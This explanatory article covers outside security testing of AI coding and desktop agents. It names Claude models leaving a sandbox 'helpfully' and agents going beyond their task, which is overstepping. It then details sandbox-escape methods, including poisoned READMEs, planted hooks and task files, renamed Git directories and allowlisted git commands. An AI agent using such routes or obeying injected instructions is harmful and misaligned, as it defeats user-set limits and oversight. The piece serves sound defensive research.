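# Independent security testing of AI coding and desktop agents: how outside researchers find isolation failures and what vendors do about them

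## What separates an AI agent from the computer it runs on?

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it read files, run commands and call tools on a user's behalf. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor work on software projects. Desktop agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork do general office work for people who may never have used a terminal. Most of these products run on the user's own computer (the host), where an agent without limits could do anything the user can, such as read private keys, delete folders or send files to a stranger. Vendors promise to prevent this with approval prompts, operating-system restrictions and virtual machines. In independent security testing, security firms, individual researchers, contest entrants and testers commissioned by vendors check whether those limits hold. They look for isolation failures,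 in which an agent, or someone steering it, affects something that the product's stated limits should put out of reach.

The model usually runs on the vendor's servers. A program on the host computer sends it the user's request and the contents of files. The model returns text that can include requests for actions, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running a command, and the program carries them out. Every control on the host acts between the model's request and its effect. None of these controls keeps the files the program sends private from the vendor. Anthropic notes in its guide to sandbox environments that Claude Code sends the files it reads to the model with or without a sandbox.

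### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a project folder and asks an agent to fix a failing test. The folder is the workspace, where the agent may read and write. The agent has to read code, edit a file and run the tests.

Agents face the fewest restrictions when reading files. At launch, Claude Code could read files without the user's approval but needed it to write, run shell commands or access the network, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. Cursor's agent can also read files outside the workspace without asking. A stricter option, listed in Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation, arrived only on 1 October 2026. One practical reason for the loose default is that ordinary development tools need libraries and certificates from all over the disk. But passwords and access keys are on the same disk, and Anthropic's sandbox documentation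 warns that commands inside Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files by default.

When the agent edits a file, the program checks the file's path against its rules. Inside the workspace, the edit may go through silently or after a prompt, depending on the mode the user has chosen. A few files in the workspace get extra protection because an agent that could rewrite them could arrange for code to run later, outside its limits. These include hooks, which are small scripts that the version-control tool Git runs automatically at certain moments, and the project files from which agents load their own settings. In Codex, for example, the folders that hold Git's data and Codex's own settings stay read-only even when the workspace around them is writable, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

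Running the tests is the hard step because a test suite is code, so permission to run it is permission to run whatever the project's files contain, including what the agent wrote a minute ago. An approval prompt can show the user the command first, or a command list can decide without the user. An allowlist permits only the commands on it, while a denylist blocks only the commands on it. Prompts and lists both rely on the command's text, which is a poor guide to its effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes ShellSieve, a tool that used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 real denylists from GitHub and then ran the proposals to see which worked. Because the same command can be written in so many ways, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

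A sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that limit which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Claude Code builds its sandbox on Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and on bubblewrap on Linux. The rules apply to the running process and every process it starts. If a test suite tries to write to the user's home folder, the operating system blocks the write, however harmless the command looked.

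The tests may also need to download a package. Egress control limits the network addresses to which an agent may send data. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in an ordinary session Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command requests a new domain. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out, because by default the proxy checks only the hostname, not the encrypted contents. OpenAI describes a similar network policy for its internal use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

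Sandboxes also block some legitimate work, so vendors allow exceptions. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. An administrator can turn these retries off. If they stay on, the sandbox's protection depends partly on who or what approves them.

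### Why a tester may start from a hostile agent

The model receives README files, code comments, web pages and tool output as text, in the same stream as the user's request. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, which the agent follows as if the user had given them. Anthropic gives the example of a poisoned README that arrives through a GitHub connector. The connector can pass every malware check and still load the file into the model's context.

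Training and filters make such attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure matters more for security because an attacker has no reason to stop at one attempt. Anthropic has also seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a user's task, with no attacker involved.

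So a tester who wants to know whether a boundary holds may assume that the agent is already following hostile instructions. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, makes this assumption in its threat model (the statement of what a system protects and against whom). It treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether an injection or the model's own error made it one. Rashidi reasons that even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if the system around it permits the action, and that a successful injection achieves nothing if the system blocks the action. A test of this kind measures only whether the boundary holds, so how often an attacker would reach the boundary has to be tested separately.

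### The trouble with asking the user

Approval prompts may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. They rely on the user, who knows what the task was, but Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of them.

Most of what a coding agent requests is harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly everything. The 93% approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that users are careless, and Anthropic does not report how many of the approved requests were dangerous. The rate does mean that users approve about thirteen requests for every one they refuse, and Anthropic found that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each. This fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. A harmful request therefore tends to arrive after a long run of approvals, when the user is paying less attention. Even an attentive user sees only a command, and the command that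 runs a test suite looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with the tests.

In Anthropic's data, experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. They supervise the overall direction of the work rather than checking each step. That may be a sensible way to use the tool, but it stops an attack only if the user sees the agent going off course and interrupts before the command finishes.

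Anthropic's first remedy was an operating-system sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, so it bears on safety only indirectly. If the sandbox already contains routine commands, most of the remaining prompts should concern steps that reach outside it, which are the ones worth reading.

Another remedy is to have a second model review actions instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for this. According to Anthropic, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on single actions, "not an isolation boundary". Cursor made a similar reviewer its recommended default in May 2026 and warns that it can allow calls the user would have blocked. Codex offers one as an option.

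### Who enforces the limit

Some limits on an agent depend on a model's judgement, including the model's training, its standing instructions and any classifier that reviews its actions. These limits shape what the agent tends to do, but well-chosen text can defeat them, and they can fail once after holding a thousand times. The operating system enforces other limits on what a process can do, and text the agent reads, such as a README, can't change them. These limits can still fail because of a flaw in the system or a careless setting.

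Much of an agent's protection belongs to neither group. The agent's own program checks paths, matches commands against lists and compares hostnames. These checks follow fixed rules, like the operating system's, but the vendor wrote them recently, and many of them examine a description of an action before it happens instead of the action itself. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading and editing files are subject to these checks and not to the sandbox, so forbidding sandboxed commands to read a folder does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it. In Anthropic's experience, the established components (hypervisors, system-call filters, container software) held, and flaws appeared in the parts it had built around them.

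### Three designs from one vendor

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about these tools, has complained that vendors rarely document sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's May 2026 post as an exception. The post compares three products, and their differences follow from where each one runs and who uses it.

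When Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container runs on gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and handles them in a separate layer. The files are deleted when the session ends. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic has to protect its own infrastructure and protect customers from each other. This setup also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's disk.

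Claude Code needs that access to be useful. Anthropic at first relied on users to judge shell commands, which is reasonable to expect of developers, and added the operating-system sandbox when users tired of reviewing them. According to the current documentation, the sandbox is off by default, covers only shell commands, and does not run on native Windows. Hooks, the file tools and local MCP servers (helper programs that give an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol) run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs without the sandbox. A user who wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

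Cowork's users cannot be expected to read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on users reviewing them. It chose a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In the first version, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine. It could access the workspace folder and Claude's settings folder on the host, but the user's credentials stayed outside. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides which commands may run unsandboxed, and an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can influence that decision. The first version of Cowork avoided this risk because it had no such process.

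Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host, because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and the code Claude writes now run in the virtual machine, while file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local MCP servers run on the host under the application's permission system. In mid-2026, organisations from the research preview were still waiting to move to this design, so both versions were in use.

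Anthropic judges that the move weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for code. But for the file tools, a path check in Anthropic's own program now stands between a hostile instruction and the rest of the disk. Previously, the barrier was a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Anthropic names one way such a check can fail. If a link inside a permitted folder points outside it, a program that approves the path before following the link will let the agent through.

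Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox from a virtual machine by the kernel each uses. A sandboxed program shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let it escape. A program in a virtual machine has its own kernel and must escape the software that runs the virtual machine before it can reach the host. He accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines for this reason, but declines to rank Seatbelt against them because the answer depends on the threat model and on how well each system is built.

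### Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor

Other vendors mostly still use operating-system sandboxes for agents that run on the user's machine. The table shows their local designs as documented in 2026. The entry for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is based on Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| Agent | Vendor | What the sandbox confines | What it leaves outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | Commands: writes only in the workspace and temporary folders, no network access by default | Connector and MCP tool calls, which approval rules govern; commands that the user or a reviewer model lets out |
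| Gemini CLI | Google | With the default macOS profile, once sandboxing is on: writes only in the project folder | Most file reads and all network access under that profile; stricter profiles and containers are optional |
| Cursor | Cursor | Shell commands: writes only in the workspace and temporary folders, network access only to listed domains | File reads across the disk by default; MCP and web-fetch calls; commands that need wider access |

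The vendors in the table disagree about how much network access to allow by default. Codex starts with the network off. Cursor allows a long built-in list of domains for package managers and language tools, including github.com, which Anthropic gives as an example of a risky broad entry. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile doesn't restrict outbound traffic at all. Anyone comparing test results across these products also has to check which version people were using, because Google ended consumer access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026 and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, as Lyalin and Mullen had announced in *An important update* (2026), while business customers kept the older tool.

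Settings also complicate the comparison because some come with the project, whose author may be the attacker. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, a project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's, but neither can weaken an administrator's policy or Cursor's fixed rules. Claude Code ignores a project's attempt to switch off file isolation, but it accepts some other project settings that loosen the sandbox, such as a list of commands to run outside it, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

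Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and his university, and treats the result as anecdotal. If it is roughly right, the approval prompt, though weak, remains the main barrier on a large share of the computers where these agents run.

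## How do outside researchers test an agent's isolation?

Outside researchers test an agent's isolation by installing the product and trying to get past the limits described in the vendor's documentation. Most start with what any customer has: the installed program, its documentation and an account with the vendor. They can examine the parts of the product that run on the host, watch which processes it starts and give the agent any instructions they like, but they cannot look inside the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers. Testers commissioned by a vendor may get more access.

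### Who the testers are and who pays them

Security firms pay staff to do this work and publish the results partly to attract customers. Pillar Security spent several months testing Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, and published its findings in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduces the findings and also describes a Pillar product that monitors for the same kind of failure. Pillar's commercial interest may well influence which flaws it looks for, but it doesn't make the findings false, and Cursor and OpenAI patched several of the flaws.

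Individual researchers can earn money through a bug bounty, a vendor's programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. The vendor pays only for reports it accepts, so a researcher who spends a month confirming that a sandbox holds earns nothing. Researchers can also submit reports to the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty that the security company Trend Micro runs for many vendors' products. The programme also benefits Trend Micro, whose enterprise business, TrendAI (2026), says its customers get protection an average of three months before the rest of the industry.

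The Zero Day Initiative also organises Pwn2Own, a contest in which individuals and company teams attack products in front of judges. Contestants learn the products' exact versions and settings when they register. For the May 2026 contest in Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative offered $40,000 for a successful attack on Claude Code or Codex and $30,000 for one on Cursor. So many people registered that the organisers restricted entry to the next contest, in October. Childs (2026) announced in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that entrants would need to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, though up to ten places would be open to researchers who had earned less. A newcomer with a good finding may therefore have to report it to the vendor's own bounty programme.

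Academic groups need results they can publish, which often means a success rate over many cases instead of one striking escape. They also report flaws to vendors. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reported four flaws before submission, using channels that included Bugcrowd and HackerOne, two platforms that handle bounty reports for vendors. The vendors acknowledged all four reports, and two led to fixes. Academic results are harder to judge when researchers test a defence they designed. Rashidi found that every paper on isolation or access control in his survey measured its defence against attacks its own authors had constructed. A high score in such a paper depends partly on how hard the researchers tried to break their defence.

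### Fix the settings and write down the promise

A tester first records the version of the agent, the operating system, the model and every setting that affects isolation, because many of these products change often. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) points out that a contestant may spend weeks on an attack against a frequently updated program and then find that it fails on the latest version.

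Settings can also determine how seriously a vendor takes a report. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a way to escape several sandboxes through Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers and has a background service outside the agent's sandbox. The tests on Cursor and Codex needed network access switched on. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended but classed the report as informational because the attack depended on configuration. Because the report included the settings, OpenAI could make that judgement and readers can dispute it.

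Next, the tester writes down what the vendor has promised, because otherwise they can't distinguish an isolation failure from ordinary behaviour that happens to be dangerous. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* describes a case in which Codex, running in an automatic mode, created configuration files that would make later package installations download from an attacker's server. The paper classes this as a sandbox bypass. However, Codex wrote all the files inside the workspace, where its sandbox allows writing, so these writes did not violate the documented file limits, even if the user later installs a malicious package. Both descriptions are useful to a user, but they call for different repairs. A stricter check on file paths would not help here, because the paths were already legitimate.

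### List what the agent can write and who trusts it

The tester then lists everything the agent can change or contact, including files in the workspace, temporary folders, network addresses and background services that accept requests. The tester also lists the programs on the host that use those things. Code editors automatically run many such programs, which look for installed versions of Python, scan Git repositories and load lists of build tasks from the project. Most of these programs were designed when people wrote the project's files themselves, or at least chose to download them.

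Pillar has published the questions it uses for this stage. For any system built around an agent, Cohen and colleagues want to know:

- how text from strangers could get to the model
- which actions the model can take directly
- which files and other data the agent can create or change
- which other programs use that material
- whether any of those programs run code free of the agent's limits
- which controls follow fixed rules and which rely on the model behaving well
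- where the agent's output could set off an action on the host

Another post in Pillar's series, *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026), shows how the answers lead to a test. It looked at Python virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own Python setup. Cursor's agent could write to these folders because they sit in the workspace. Cursor's bundled Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, read the folders by running the Python program it found inside. Cursor's design therefore depended on the assumption that files in the workspace do nothing until the user decides to run them, which Lisichkin could test.

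Pillar also lists questions for companies to ask vendors before buying an agent. The list adds some points that a tester would want to check, such as which commands skip approval, whether the rules examine a command's name or its actual effects, and whether the product can tell files the user created from files the agent created.

Neither list explicitly includes what the agent can read or where it can send that data. The question about what the model can do directly could cover this, but a tester might easily miss it. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read credential files by default, so a tester who considered only what the agent writes would overlook an obvious way for a password to leak. The lists' emphasis on writing fits Pillar's product, which records what an agent wrote and which program then ran it.

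### Show the effect and find its cause

Testers usually tell the agent directly to perform the action under test. Lisichkin did this because it makes a result easiest to reproduce. He argues that the same instructions would work if an attacker hid them in a README or a code comment. This is plausible, but his posts on Docker and on virtual environments give no success rate for hidden instructions.

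The effect used to demonstrate an escape should be harmless and easy to recognise. In both posts, Lisichkin made the Mac's Calculator open from outside the sandbox. A program that can do this could also run something harmful there, so the tester doesn't need to steal a real password to prove the escape. A sensible control is to first try the forbidden action directly from inside the sandbox. If the operating system doesn't block it, the sandbox may be off, and the test can't show an escape.

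The tester also has to find out which program caused the effect. In the Python case, Lisichkin had his planted file record what had started it. It was the Cursor process that runs editor extensions, so Cursor knew which component to repair. He then checked whether the most obvious repair, forbidding the agent to write to folders with the usual names for virtual environments, would work. It would not, because the extension recognised an environment by the files inside it, and the attack still worked from folders with other names. This extra test took little effort, and it could spare Cursor a patch that the next researcher would get around.

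Over weeks of experiments, a tester's computer accumulates old approvals, changed settings and leftover files, and any of these might be why an attack works. Repeating the test on a clean installation rules them out. Pwn2Own requires contestants to work this way, attacking a copy of the product in its default configuration on a fully updated operating system. They get three attempts of ten minutes each.

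Testing the same idea on other products shows whether a flaw is specific to one vendor or common across the industry. Lisichkin sent near-identical findings about Docker to Cursor, OpenAI and Google. Cursor fixed the problem, OpenAI paid for the report but declined to issue a public vulnerability identifier, and Google's Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. *GhostApproval*, by the security firm Wiz, describes testing one weakness in approval prompts on six coding assistants. All six had variations of it, ranging in severity from a fixable interface fault to code that could run before the user had authorised anything.

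The report to the vendor has to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Pwn2Own's required write-up, a reasonable model, must include the product's version, the steps, an explanation of each technique and any preconditions that affect success. Testers are probably most tempted to play down the preconditions, since each one makes a flaw look less serious. But a retest after a fix means little unless it uses the same conditions. In the Docker case, Lisichkin found that the attack no longer worked on Cursor's next build.

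### An invented assessment

Suppose a tester examines a coding agent. Its vendor promises that the agent cannot write to Git's own folder, that project tasks never start without the user's approval, and that a reviewer model will block commands from running outside the sandbox unless the user asked for them. The manual also tells users to check code the agent writes before running it themselves. The marker in every test is a small, harmless text file that should never appear in the user's home folder.

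| What the agent may try to write | Host program that reads it | Promised limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of build tasks | The editor's task runner | No task starts without approval | Failed: the marker appeared when the tester reopened the project, with no prompt |
| A Git hook | Git, when the editor calls it | The agent cannot write to Git's folder | Held on the routes tried: the operating system blocked every write |
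| A build script | The user's own terminal | None; the manual tells users to check the code first | No isolation failure: the marker appeared, but only after the tester ran the script by hand |
| A notes file with hidden instructions | The agent's own program, which passes the notes to the model in the next session | The reviewer model stops commands outside the sandbox that the user did not ask for | Undecided: the marker appeared in none of 20 attempts |

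The marker in the first row is enough to prove a failure, because the vendor's promise allowed no exceptions. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the tester has shown only that certain ways of writing to Git's folder fail, and someone else may think of another. The build script is worth warning users about even though the vendor kept its promise. The 20 failed attacks in the last row are not enough to show that the limit works, because the same attack could still succeed in a sizeable share of attempts.

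### Why 20 failures are not enough

A language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so an attack that depends on the model has a success rate. Call that rate p, and suppose it stays the same across independent attempts. The chance that the attack fails 20 times in a row is then (1 − p)^20. To find how high p could be, the tester asks at what rate a run of 20 failures would happen only 5% of the time:

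(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If an attack fails in all 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works about one time in seven. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try many times, since 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

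The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. The tester should start a new session each time, because an agent that has just refused an instruction may be more likely to refuse the next one. The model also has to stay the same, which is hard to guarantee when it runs on the vendor's servers. And 20 attempts with one wording give a bound for that wording only. For example, Rashidi describes a study of how often agents go beyond their task, with about 7,500 runs across four products. Removing one explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate at which Claude Code went beyond its task from 0.0% to 17.1%.

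The program around the model also matters. *NameTrap* (2026) tested an attack that uses variable names to steer coding agents into writing insecure code. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time in Claude Code and about 9% in Codex. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of weaknesses, so they don't fairly rank the products, and insecure code is a separate problem from isolation. But they do show that success rates should be reported with the names of both the model and the agent program.

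Fixed code, such as a path check or a command list, is much easier to judge than a model's behavior because it gives the same result whenever it gets the same input under the same conditions. One clean demonstration proves that the flaw exists in that version with those settings, and the vendor can repeat it and see the same result. Some flaws depend on timing and take several tries to trigger, but one success still proves that they exist. When an attack depends on the model, one success proves only that it can work, and a vendor who tries it five times may see it fail every time.

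Many attacks on agents succeed only if the model follows a hostile instruction and a boundary then fails. A tester who gives the instruction openly largely removes the uncertainty about whether the model will follow it, and can prove the boundary failure on its own. The Zero Day Initiative made this approach a contest rule for October 2026. Prompts should not depend on a particular model, and every entry must exploit a separate flaw in the coding agent itself. On the first day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026), Ikotas Labs exploited Codex through a single argument injection bug, a flaw in which one program passes on text that another mistakes for an option.

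### Searching for flaws with language models

Testers now use the same kind of tool they test. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a Trend Micro writer joined sessions where contestants explained their attacks on some of the AI products and answered questions about their use of AI. All of these contestants had used a language model at some point. Nearly everyone had used one for the required write-up, and teams that did not speak English found it useful for translation. Many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, while some had used AI mainly to develop an attack, in particular to hide it from security software. Trend Micro's summary generalizes to every team at the contest, but the evidence comes only from the sessions the writer attended.

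Everyone who discussed the search for flaws reported a high rate of false positives, where the model pointed to weaknesses that didn't exist. Trend Micro argues that speed matters more than accuracy, since searching by hand also leads to many dead ends. That seems right as long as the results are easy to check. Isolation flaws often are, because the tester can run the suspected attack and see whether the marker appears. ShellSieve, the denylist-testing tool, filters its language model's suggestions in the same way. False positives cause more trouble when someone sends them to a vendor without checking.

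The author also tried coding agents for this work and found their methods surprisingly basic. The agents searched files for text, ran short Python scripts and downloaded related material, but did not use the specialised tools that analyse a program mathematically. Even so, they read large amounts of code far faster than a person could, including code in languages the author knew less well. The author got very close to working attacks before the agent flagged the conversation as a possible policy violation. None of the contestants in the author's sessions reported using Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. The author considers the public version, Fable 5, too limited to be much use to security researchers.

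From this experience, the author suspects that the program around the model may matter more than the model, though one person's impression can't establish that. Rashidi's survey includes an experiment in which researchers gave five agent programs the same underlying model and 33 security challenges. No single program was consistently best, and a combination of programs did better than any of them alone. The program therefore makes a difference, but because the model never changed, the experiment can't show which of the two matters more.

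More searching also seems to be producing more reports. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, according to Google figures cited by Infosecurity Magazine. The figures are not specific to AI agents, and they don't show how much of the rise AI caused. Google also found that half of the flaws it believed AI had discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. That difference may reflect where researchers point their tools as much as what the tools are good at finding.

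Researchers who all search with similar AI tools may find the same flaws. Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese security company DEVCORE, who led the winning team at Berlin, argues this in the company's *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026). His team found its Microsoft Exchange flaw in a week with AI as a supporting tool, but developed its attack on the Edge browser entirely by hand. DEVCORE sells the skills of human researchers, so it has a reason to stress what AI misses. The contest partly supports his argument. Four teams attacked Claude Code with similar bugs, and the judges ruled two of the entries collisions, meaning that someone else had already found the flaw. But Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in all three coding agents largely to the common developer tools they rely on, and teams studying those tools might have found the same flaws without AI.

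## Which isolation failures recur in coding agents?

A few design mistakes recur across vendors. Many of those found outside the Pwn2Own contests also involve common developer tools such as Git, code editors and Docker. Cohen and colleagues sorted Pillar Security's seven findings into four classes: denylists that miss a feature of the operating system, project settings that the host executes, commands judged safe by name alone, and privileged background services that the agent can reach from its sandbox. Three months earlier, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber had described escapes from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, a study for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences. That study and the public vulnerability records add two more classes: file paths interpreted one way when checked and another when written to, and settings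 files that did not yet exist when the sandbox applied its protections.

### Denylists that miss an operating-system feature

Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent. On macOS it confines the agent's commands with Seatbelt, the system that Claude Code also uses. A Seatbelt profile can forbid everything except what a program needs, or permit everything except what looks dangerous. Google chose the second approach, which is easier to maintain and rarely makes a program crash. However, it relies on the profile's author to list every dangerous operation, which is unrealistic because macOS has a great many services and file-system features, and two that are harmless alone may be dangerous together.

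Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that two macOS features together let Antigravity's agent escape its sandbox. The first, Launch Services, opens applications outside the sandbox of the program that requested them. To prevent abuse, macOS tags the files that a sandboxed program creates and refuses to launch them. Antigravity's sandbox profile allowed the second, a file-system feature that let the agent create files without the tag. Apple had restricted a similar trick in 2023, but its fix had no effect under such a permissive profile.

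The attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode (on by default), turned on the terminal sandbox and let commands run without approval. Lisichkin argues that people stop requiring approval once they tire of prompts, and that those who turned on the sandbox believe it protects them. That is plausible, but he has no figures for how many people use this combination of settings.

The fix is to deny everything by default. Developers then have to find out which services each tool needs, and Lisichkin warns of a week of unexplained hangs. By Lisichkin's account, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI had already done this work, and the Launch Services route was closed in all three.

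### Project settings that the host executes

In the Python case, Cursor wrongly assumed that project files do nothing until the user runs them. Lisichkin proposed either turning off the Python extension's automatic scan or blocking the agent from creating or changing the files that make up a Python environment, whatever the folder's name. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

Three more of Pillar's findings rest on the same assumption. Claude Code lets a project define its own hooks, commands that run automatically at set points such as the end of the agent's turn. Cursor also accepted hooks in Claude Code's format, so that teams could use both products. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, showed that Cursor's agent could write such a hook from inside the sandbox, and that Cursor would then run it on the host without asking. He suspects that designers guard their own product's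 settings folder and treat support for another product's format as harmless plumbing. The agent didn't have to write the file, either. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that a malicious workspace could supply it. (A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product.)

Cohen recommends, at minimum, an approval prompt that names the command and the file it came from. He prefers to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which seems right, since users approve most prompts. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0 and rated its severity 8.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scoring method.

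Google built Antigravity on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, so it inherited a feature that can run a project's tasks as soon as someone opens the folder. Antigravity's file tools blocked writes to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the file that lists tasks. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) used this gap to get past Secure Mode. The attack took effect only after the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, so his planted instructions had the agent request a restart. He argues that adding the missing file to the denylist would not protect the next file that gets overlooked. Even a strict allowlist would control only what the agent writes, but the danger comes from the editor running it. He wants the editor to stop running agent-written settings automatically. This would also restrict users less than a ban on writing them, because setting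 up build tasks is a reasonable job for a coding agent.

Cursor forbade its agent to write to Git's settings file at the usual path, because those settings can name helper programs for Git to run. But Cohen (2026) showed in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that a repository can keep its data in a folder with any name. The agent created such a repository, and Cursor's Git extension, which runs outside the sandbox, found it and ran the planted helper. Cohen proposes that the sandbox protect Git's settings wherever Git keeps them, and that the extension switch off helper programs while it scans and ask the user before trusting a repository that appeared during an agent's session. Cursor patched this flaw in 3.0.0 too. It had already fixed one escape through poorly protected Git settings in version 2.5, according to a record kept by the security company Intruder.

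Git settings can also cause harm when the agent writes nothing, because many agents run Git in the background to learn about a project. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings that show how attackers can exploit this behavior in seven coding agents. An ordinary clone of a repository does not copy the malicious setting, so the victim has to receive the project as a folder with Git's data already inside, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, as Manifold explained in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Colleagues and consultants do share projects this way.

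grith, a company that sells a security layer for coding agents, tried the attack against three Git configurations. It succeeded against ordinary Git and against Git with a safeguard from 2022 that people often recommend. It failed when the calling program blanked the dangerous setting, which Claude Code now does on every call. This was a small test on one version of Git, but anyone can repeat it, and Manifold recommends the same repair.

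Blanking one Git setting is still a denylist. Codex had the flaw that grith tested, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) scores at 7.3. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a more severe flaw, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) scores at 9.8. When a user opened a repository's folder, Codex's desktop app inspected the repository, and other Git settings could make Git run an attacker's program without a prompt or any involvement of the model. A Pwn2Own contestant found this flaw, and OpenAI has issued an update, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). Blanking the first setting would not have stopped this attack. Running background Git calls inside the sandbox would limit the damage from both flaws, and from attacks through settings that nobody has thought of yet.

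### Commands judged safe by name

Codex kept a built-in list of commands that could run outside its sandbox and without approval because they supposedly only display information. One was the Git command that shows a past change, which can also write text of the caller's choice to a file when given certain options. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this command to change Git's settings so that Git ran a planted program the next time the user compared two versions of a file. In the same demonstration, Codex asked for approval before a download because the download command was not on the list. Being on the list exempted a command from every other control, so none of them could catch an error in the list.

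OpenAI rated the flaw 8.6 and patched it in version 0.95.0, four weeks after Fogel's report. Codex now inspects a Git command's arguments and requires approval unless the command is read-only, according to Mend.io's database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026). The entry lists several other Git commands and options that could bypass the old check. Fogel had warned that Git has so many options that someone would need to audit each one. The simplest alternative he offered was to remove Git from the list, though that would mean more prompts.

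Inspecting arguments can also fail if the checker reads a command differently from the shell. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), published seven months after the patch, describes a flaw in which Codex's checker and PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, interpreted one marker differently, so a Git command that writes files again ran without approval. On macOS and Linux, the attack worked only if PowerShell had been installed separately. OpenAI has issued an update for this flaw as well, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

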